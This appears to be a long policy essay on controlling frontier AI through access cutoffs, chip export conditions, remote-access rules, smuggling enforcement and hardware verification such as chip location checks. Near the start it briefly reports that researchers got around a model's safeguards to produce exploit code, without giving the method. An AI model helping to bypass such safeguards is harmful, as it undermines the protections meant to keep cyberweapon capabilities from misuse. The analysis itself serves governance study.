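The terms of the letters are fairly well documented, because Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios each saw at least one of them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two legal grounds Lutnick gave on 12 June. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule on items at risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave no detailed facts to support either ground. Members of Congress asked for the factual basis six days later, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

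The reason for the letter is disputed. Anthropic confirms that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but the two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

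Anthropic says the method exposed some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same exploitation task could do it, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

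Other explanations for the order have less support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* adds the theories that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

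The confusion makes the order a weaker threat to other developers, because they can't tell what they would have to do to avoid the same treatment. Hoefer describes two standards a government could use. It could restrict a model only if the model adds something dangerous to what people can already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's tests of other models would be a strong defence under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. The US government already tests frontier models before release, but according to Hoefer it has not published a standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

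### A legal shortcut or a weapon

Rozenshtein, a law professor, sees the episode as a use of great power without a clear legal standard. He finds the government's use of export law plausible but uncertain. Model weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had taken the narrower view of the law in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should establish a process with meaningful standards.

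Christakis disputes the claim, common in Europe at the time, that Washington had used a "kill switch" against its allies. The administration had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. When that failed, it had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American model. The main law on economic emergencies requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw a product. Export law was immediately available, and the order distinguished people by nationality because that law does. Christakis still criticises that distinction, which shut out allied security teams and did nothing about American criminals.

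The two readings are compatible, since Rozenshtein is mainly concerned with how the government used its power and Christakis with whom it targeted. If Christakis is right, the case provides little evidence about whether Washington would deliberately cut off France while Americans kept their access. A coalition would have to make that threat credible to get France to obey a rule. Washington's intent matters less to a French bank, which lost the model either way and would need longer to rebuild its software around another supplier than a government might need to change its intentions.

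### Who obeyed whom

The case shows that a government can remove access to a leading model within hours, but it is not evidence that removal makes users adopt a rule, because nobody demanded anything of them. A software company in India, for example, could not have regained access by behaving differently.

Anthropic changed its behaviour under government pressure. But the government coerced it by threatening criminal and civil penalties, which is ordinary law enforcement by a state against a company on its own territory. Bove adds that Anthropic had another reason to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a hostile government could have disrupted the sale. It is hard to say how much Anthropic conceded, because it had already been working with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release, and its chief executive had called for a government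 power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived.

The order may also have influenced other companies. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The company described this as a short-term step towards wider release. It may have complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, or it might have agreed anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell a successful threat from ordinary cooperation, which also complicates measuring how often economic sanctions succeed.

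The second letter looks more useful than the first for coercing foreigners. A ban that switches off a model worldwide punishes people who have done nothing, including the coalition's own citizens. With a list of approved organisations, a government can add one that cooperates and remove one that doesn't. Producing such a list for just over 100 organisations, all American, took two weeks. Doing the same for hundreds of millions of users would require reliable identity checks, and approved customers could still pass requests to the model on behalf of people not on the list.

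Lutnick's handling of the list is also relevant to q, the chance of losing access despite complying. He restored access after Anthropic made its commitments, which is some assurance that cooperation is rewarded. But he reserved the right to change the list at any time, so the organisations on it had little reason to rely on their access. A fixed rule would have given them more certainty but reduced the government's freedom.

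### How the people cut off responded

In Europe, the order strengthened calls for independence. Christakis reports that French politicians from across the spectrum took it as proof that relying on foreign technology was dangerous. Jordan Bardella urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others could switch off. A European Commission spokesperson said the order showed the need for more technological sovereignty. But Christakis warns against giving up the American models now, because European banks and hospitals could use them to find weaknesses before attackers do.

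More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies find out which of their internal tools sent requests to the suspended models and consider rerouting or disabling them. A company that has done this once will find it easier to switch models if it loses access again.

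The United States guards against the same kind of dependence. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, that required national security agencies to ensure no company could disable an AI system without the government's approval if their forces relied on it. The United States can hardly expect other governments to accept this risk from a foreign supplier when it won't accept it from its own suppliers.

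European governments had faced a similar choice when they decided to build Galileo as an alternative to GPS. For years, the American military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. President Clinton ended this in May 2000, but European governments still agreed in March 2002 to fund Galileo. They wanted independence in case they lost access to GPS, but they also wanted the industrial benefits.

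Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began offering services in December 2016, almost fifteen years after the decision to fund it. Europe depended on GPS throughout that time. A threat to cut off access can therefore remain effective for years after the target decides to build a substitute, if the substitute takes that long to build.

A government could replace a foreign AI model faster than a satellite navigation system, because it can start with an open-weight model, but the replacement would be harder to keep up to date. Navigation satellites last for more than a decade, while a model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so most countries can't afford to keep pace. They recommend that smaller states combine protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, their own capacity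 to run models, open-weight models as a fallback, and shared regional projects.

A coalition that cuts off access to models may not secure lasting obedience, because the cutoff can encourage others to develop alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, lists technologies where strict American controls encouraged foreign alternatives, including night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and high-performance computers. He says the alternatives may be worse than the American products but are better than nothing. He also warns that looser controls would let more technology reach China and Russia, and he sees no clearly better policy.

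### The record of economic sanctions

Economic sanctions provide many more cases to study than AI does. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott studied cases going back to the First World War. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, and about a third of the cases qualified.

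The political scientist Robert Pape rejected most of these successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott had counted 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. Pape accepted only 5 of them, a little under 5 per cent of the 115 cases. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and he found no evidence that the target had conceded in 8 more.

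Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a success for sanctions. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott gave sanctions credit for contributing to a result alongside other pressure, whereas Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force. Pape's figure is therefore more relevant to a coalition that hopes to rule through access to models alone. A coalition that also has armies and other sources of pressure might reasonably expect a success rate closer to Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's higher figure.

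Both figures could understate the power of threats, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Suppose a coalition makes 100 threats. Sixty targets give in at once, and the coalition cuts off the other 40, of which 2 later concede. Counting only the cut-offs gives a success rate of 5 per cent, although the coalition got its way 62 times out of 100. The targets most likely to be sanctioned are those that have decided they can bear it, so imposed sanctions are a biased sample of all threats.

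But a threat also leads to no sanctions when the target ignores it and the coalition then drops it. If that had happened with 30 of those 60 targets, the true success rate would be 32 per cent. The selection argument is a good reason not to treat 5 per cent, or a third, as the chance that a threat will work, but it doesn't show that the true chance is high.

### Where model access fits

Sanctions tend to work better when the sender acts quickly, the demand is modest, and the target trades heavily with the sender and is on good terms with it. A provider can easily cut off access to a hosted model quickly. Customers also can't store up a model's future answers to use after a cut-off, as a country can with oil.

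Cutting off access gives a developer less power over a target that can switch to another model. The target loses the difference in value between the model it had and the best one it can still use, plus the cost of switching. Suppose a government values a leading model at 100 a year and another American company's model at 90, and switching costs 5. If the leading model's developer cuts it off, it loses 15 in the first year. If every American developer does so and the best open-weight model is worth 70 to it, it loses 35. A single company therefore has little power to coerce, and the quality of open-weight models limits the power of even a united group. The June 2026 cut-off covered only two models from one company, and Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

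A cut-off does moderate harm to the coalition itself at first, but the harm grows the longer it lasts. According to Rozenshtein, the government wanted to settle the dispute quickly because a prolonged ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Sanctions against governments often take years to work, and no AI developer has yet gone that long without a large part of its foreign revenue.

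Friendly countries are the easiest to threaten with a loss of access, because they have built the most on American models. The threat could be fairly effective at getting an allied government to accept a small demand, such as checking the identity of people who use a model with strong hacking skills, because the government would give up little and keep access to useful models. China, the country a coalition would probably most want to restrain, is harder to threaten because it already has its own developers.

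A ban on training frontier models would be much harder to enforce by cutting off access. To comply, the target would have to give up the project that could free it from the coalition, which would leave it more dependent and more vulnerable to the next threat. A government might refuse even if losing access would hurt it more this year than its own model would help, because it would expect the coalition to make further demands.

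## Supplying chips only to those who accept the rules

A government that would not give up its own frontier project under threat might still accept a lighter rule in exchange for a steady supply of chips. The coalition states its conditions and sells chips to anyone who meets them. The conditions can include inspections, which give the coalition information it would lose if it cut the buyer off.

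### The bargain

A buyer will accept the conditions if the value of the chips, minus what it loses by complying, is more than the value of whatever it could get by refusing. Suppose a government values the chips at 100 and would lose 20 by complying. Accepting leaves it with 80, so it will accept if the substitute it could put together from Chinese and smuggled chips is worth 60, and refuse if that substitute is worth more than 80.

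Getting the buyer to keep its promise is harder, because chips keep working after delivery. A government that received five years' supply in one shipment could break the rules the next day and lose very little. The coalition therefore has to deliver in instalments. Fast progress in chip design helps, since a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new chips.

Belfield proposes an international regime based on this exchange. Each state would first regulate its own developers. A company planning a training run above a threshold, currently about 10²⁶ operations, would notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model's weights from theft, accept audits of its data centres and share the results of safety tests. A new International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a state without a certified system could not import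 advanced chips.

The agreement would begin with a unique identifier for every advanced chip and a registry of these chips. Random audits and records of who holds each chip would follow, and later perhaps features built into the chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge concentrations of chips unnecessary.

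His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

Belfield's bargain would require states to give up less than the nuclear one, because a state with a certified system could still train frontier models. But the chips they receive in return would be easier to misuse than reactor fuel. Ordinary reactor fuel needs much more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas the chips that run a country's hospital software could train a forbidden model without any modification if there were enough of them. The inspections would therefore have to continue for as long as the chips worked.

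Other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that the nuclear powers kept their weapons. Chip-producing countries could avoid a similar complaint by holding their own developers to the standard they set for buyers. But President Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept the American testing framework voluntary, so the United States might itself fail a strict certification. Other governments would be less willing to accept binding inspections if the main supplier did not accept them too.

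### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to set worldwide conditions on the supply of advanced AI chips. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export these chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
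|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Second | Most of the world | A cap for each country equal to about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027 |
| Third | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes, plus Macau | Almost none |

The bargain applied mainly to second-tier countries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule as a way to supply chips to those willing to accept certain safety and security conditions. A company could get more chips by meeting security standards for its data centres, and a government could double its national cap by signing a technology security agreement with the United States. Small orders were exempt, up to a limit of roughly 1,700 advanced chips per customer per year according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

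The rule also introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Open weights were exempt, so a developer could escape the control by publishing the weights.

Many friendly governments disliked their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, and Poland, a NATO ally, had a cap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in May 2025, amid protests from industry, partners and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies had been due to start complying within days. The administration did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, which removed both the tiers and the control on model weights.

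So nobody knows whether second-tier governments would have kept to the terms. The protests suggest that ranking friendly countries hurts a coalition politically, even before it refuses chips to any of them.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals mainly with remote access. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity would provide about 24 per cent of China's compute by the end of 2026. About three-quarters of that capacity was in Southeast Asia.

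Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance". These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any of 19 other countries under US arms embargoes.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore

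12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system also exceed it, according to The National Law Review.

This is a small data centre by frontier standards. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But the Bureau reviews applications above the threshold case by case rather than refusing them automatically.

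A low threshold makes it harder to get around the rule by dividing an order. But if each site were counted separately, a Chinese company could still assemble 50,000 H100s by renting 750 at each of 67 data centres. The rule therefore counts "linked data centres" as one. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. A company that used all 67 sites for a single training run would probably trigger the rule. It might not if it ran separate copies of a finished model at each site, since the copies wouldn't need to communicate.

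The rule also does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

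Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of countries already under such a requirement at about 40. The exemption for American companies requires monthly reports on who received which chips, how many and where, so the US government learns more about where the chips are even when it does not restrict them.

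When deciding on licences for the five countries, the Bureau will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. Like Belfield's plan, the rule makes a state's chip supply depend on its regulation, but Washington alone judges whether a state qualifies, and it does so by whether the state keeps chips from China. A Brazilian company could train a model of any size for its own use without breaking the rule, so the rule is little evidence of whether governments would accept limits on frontier training in exchange for chips.

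The rule may still change, since the Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, published by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney on 3 December 2026, mentions no amendment.

### Data-centre operators as enforcers

American officials cannot monitor every customer of every foreign data centre, so the rule makes the companies in the supply chain do much of the monitoring.

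A chip seller has to ask a foreign data centre how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. Otherwise the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, and the seller risks penalties. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to investigate its customers and keep records, even if it has never dealt with an American official.

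The rule still applies after delivery, and WilmerHale explains that it covers anyone who holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. If a Malaysian data centre stops serving local banks and starts supplying a Chinese developer above the threshold, US law treats the change as a transfer that needs permission. Suppliers must warn recipients of this requirement when they deliver chips without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers a middleman that rents the chips to train a model and then supplies the model to a company in a listed country.

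The chance that a breach leads to a sanction, p, therefore depends partly on operators who earn their income from the customers they are supposed to refuse. Conditional supply also gives the coalition more influence over honest companies with long-term plans than over smugglers. An established operator has good reason to comply, because losing access to the next generation of chips could ruin its business. A shell company set up to buy one large shipment has little to lose, because it does not expect a second.

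The legal basis is uncertain for the same reason as in the Anthropic case. The Bureau previously advised that its regulations did not cover remote use, and Congress has not passed the bill that would change that, which the Bureau had supported. The Bureau now says a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, including data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the compute. It has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Operators who relied on the earlier advice may conclude that following Washington's current guidance will not protect them later.

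Governments in the region have cooperated so far. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the government promised to tell data centres not to serve companies on the US blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The bank CIMB estimated that in its worst case the restrictions would reduce Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses.

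These responses fit the earlier expectation that friendly, dependent countries will accept modest demands. But they are promises made within days of the rule, and it will take much longer to learn whether Malaysian data centres turn away Chinese customers.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are rough. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation, cites experts who think illegal networks have moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of banned chips there, but it gives no method for the figure. The earlier estimate that smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute is also highly uncertain. Analysts can compare a manufacturer's sales with the chips they can locate, but a chip they can't find may be in China or in a legal data centre that nobody has counted.

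Prosecutions don't show how much smuggling goes undetected. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in a smuggling case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China.

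The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it can be to find out what happened to a shipment of chips. Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The company installed chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, apparently to serve customers in China remotely.

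In September 2024, an official from the Bureau visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. People familiar with the inspection told the New York Times that some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, which made officials worry that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the inspection. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence, as Tayyar recounts.

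The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company and more than two years after the inspection.

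A Reuters report in the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) links the listing to criticism from lawmakers and officials after news of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, and China calls the suspicion groundless. According to *How Jensen Huang fell* (2026), the Attorney General said in mid-November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy.

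The listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of its own Singapore subsidiary a mistake, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Prosecutors had charged nobody by 13 November, according to Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair*.

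Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the timetable shows would-be smugglers that a company could operate for two years after the first inspection before facing the main government sanction, and could keep using the chips it already had. Nvidia acted sooner than the government, which suggests that manufacturers may enforce the rules more effectively than blacklists do, but only if they are willing to give up the sales.

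### When the terms keep changing

The United States has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, by requiring a licence for them. In July it promised to grant licences. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect by allowing case-by-case approval of chips in that class. By the end of May, the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional data reported by Head Topics. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100. If most of the chips were H200s, the approvals covered roughly as much computing power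 as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. The approved chips may not all be delivered, however, and Beijing has discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200.

In September 2025 the Bureau extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. That November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the extension for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a licence. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether the loophole this was meant to close had ever existed.

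The government was also divided when it issued the November rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written. Buyers had reason to be unsure which part of the government would write the next rule.

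Buyers have less reason to obey if the supplier may cut them off anyway. Suppose a year's supply is worth 10 to a buyer after the costs of compliance, and let q be the chance each year that the supplier cuts off a buyer who has obeyed. The supply will last 1/q years on average, so the bargain is worth 10/q, ignoring any discount for later years. If q is 0.1, the bargain is worth 100, and the buyer would not give it up to gain 30 by breaking a rule. If q is 0.5, it is worth only 20, and the buyer would do better to break the rule even if it were certain to lose all future supply.

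Easing restrictions can also weaken the bargain. China became eligible for H200s without agreeing to regulate its frontier developers, and Washington suspended the ownership rule after trade talks. A government deciding whether to accept Washington's conditions might hope to get the chips later through a trade deal instead.

Some rule changes are unavoidable, because a threshold set in 2026 will become outdated as chips and algorithms improve, and officials have to respond when buyers find a loophole. A supplier could limit the damage from these changes by publishing in advance how the threshold will change and letting buyers keep what they acquired under the old terms. Claiming that a 2023 rule already prohibited arrangements many companies thought were legal makes the damage worse.

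Malaysia's promise to comply shows that an unreliable supplier can still get cooperation from a country with few alternatives and a large data-centre industry to protect. Belfield's agreement would require governments to do much more than screen customers. They would have to pass laws, admit inspectors and accept limits on their own developers for decades, and they would want more assurance about future supply than the United States has given since 2025.

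## Rules carried out by chips, data centres and models

Belfield's agreement would need inspectors for as long as the chips kept working, and many governments would rather not let them in. Some of the inspectors' work could be done by technical enforcement, in which hardware or software prevents or reports a breach. Engineers have built chips that can identify themselves and report on their own condition, and researchers have designed others that would stop working when their owner's permission expired.

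### Code and law

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that behaviour is regulated by four forces, which are law, social norms, markets and architecture. By architecture he meant the physical or digital environment people act in. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers even if they don't know the speed limit or fear a fine. On the internet the architecture is code, so the people who write the code regulate everyone who uses it.

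Officials mostly enforce a law against unauthorised training runs after the breach. They have to discover the run, establish who was responsible and impose a penalty, and by then the developer has the model. A chip that blocks the run stops the breach before or during the attempt, without a trial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before they pay wages, while officials have to chase other unpaid tax later.

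Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that prevention could also restrain actors whom punishment can't, such as terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

But a machine can apply only rules it can check. No chip can apply the rule "do not build a dangerous model". A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run is much easier to program, although someone still has to define where one run ends and the next begins. The limit will block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, and more dangerous ones will get through as algorithms improve. Until someone changes its instructions, a chip will also apply the limit in cases the lawmakers didn't foresee, where a judge could make an exception.

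*Superintelligence and Law* used the phrase "perfect enforcement" for AI agents that catch every infraction. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had used it in *The Future of the Internet* (2008) when writing about devices that stay connected to their manufacturer after the sale. In one of his examples, the satellite television company EchoStar lost a patent case to its rival TiVo in 2006, and a Texas court ordered it to disable the recording function in most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes. EchoStar could have done this remotely, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

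Zittrain worried that governments would be tempted to use this kind of control because it is so convenient. Perfect enforcement prevents people from ignoring a bad rule and showing that nothing terrible happens when they do. It also spreads mistakes, since a faulty rule in a chip's software could stop every data centre that uses the chip, whereas a wrongly decided court case harms the people involved in it.

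### Where a chip is

Location verification relies on a secret key inside the chip. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is new. The server then measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means that the chip is no further away than

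300 × t / 2 km.

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Such a reply to a landmark in Singapore would rule out the Chinese mainland and Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Ruling them out from Bangkok requires a reply within about 5 milliseconds, because the Chinese border is only a little over 800 km away.

The chip is usually closer than the bound suggests. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, note that signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would put the same chip within 1,000 km. Allowing for the time the chip takes to sign the reply would reduce that distance further. But the verifier can rely only on the 1,500 km figure, because it does not know what equipment lies between the landmark and the chip.

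A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply may only mean that the network was busy. Each extra millisecond that the verifier allows for busy networks adds 150 km to the upper bound on the chip's distance. Rajaraman and colleagues propose avoiding the public internet by building a 5G radio into the chip's package. In their simulation, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the slowest one the verifier would accept was 2.6 milliseconds, or about 400 km of uncertainty, compared with 39 milliseconds, or about 5,900 km, on ordinary 5G. They simulated one device in an otherwise idle network, so the gap could be larger in a real data centre.

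Even a good system will sometimes reject a chip that hasn't moved. Rajaraman's team set their time limit so that one in a thousand replies from unmoved chips arrives too late. A verifier that checked 10,000 such chips every hour would get about 240 false failures a day. The team therefore suggests flagging a chip only when it fails at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. An unmoved chip would do that by chance about once in a million such periods.

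A successful check shows that a chip was within a certain distance of the landmark at a certain moment, provided that the chip's key is still secret and the landmark is trustworthy. It doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese developer renting chips in Malaysia would pass. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the check also can't find a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be running and connected.

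At the end of 2026, this kind of timed check was a prototype being developed into a product. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. They put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, which is trivial for a large chipmaker. They think governments could deploy it in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rated the method highly feasible, but estimated that it would take two to four years.

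### What a chip is doing

Once the coalition knows where a chip is, it may also want a usage meter, which counts the operations the chip performs. If 10,000 H100s run for a month at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak, they complete about 10²⁵ operations. The total would be the same whether the chips had trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones or answered customers' questions. An auditor can therefore use the meter to prove that a data centre has not done enough work to break a limit, but if the total is high, the auditor still has to find out what the work was.

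Belfield describes a simpler proposal, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with other work may not answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is in use but not what it is computing. The auditor needs to test only a small sample. If a secret training run occupied 5 per cent of a data centre's chips, an auditor who tested 60 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one involved in the run. Chips doing permitted work would fail too, so the test is most useful in a data centre whose owner claims that the chips are idle.

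Attestation gives more detail. The chip takes a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware and settings, signs it and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with the expected value. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already does some metering and attestation. For metering, a program on the data centre's computers collects data on each chip's utilisation, power consumption and temperature. For attestation, Nvidia says the service can check daily that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, though only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

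That check covers the chip, not the job it is running. Workload attestation, which is still at the research stage, would show that a training run used certain code or stayed under a certain number of operations. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the hardware protection in AI chips did not yet extend to jobs that use several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that it would add this. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Software alone could in theory prove what a computer had done without revealing the data, but according to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, such proofs take far too much computation to be practical for AI.

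### Permission that runs out

A chip could also require a licence, a signed message that allows it to operate until a certain date. The chip would check the signature and stop working if a new licence didn't arrive before that date. The issuer could require licences only for large jobs, so a hospital running a small model would never need one.

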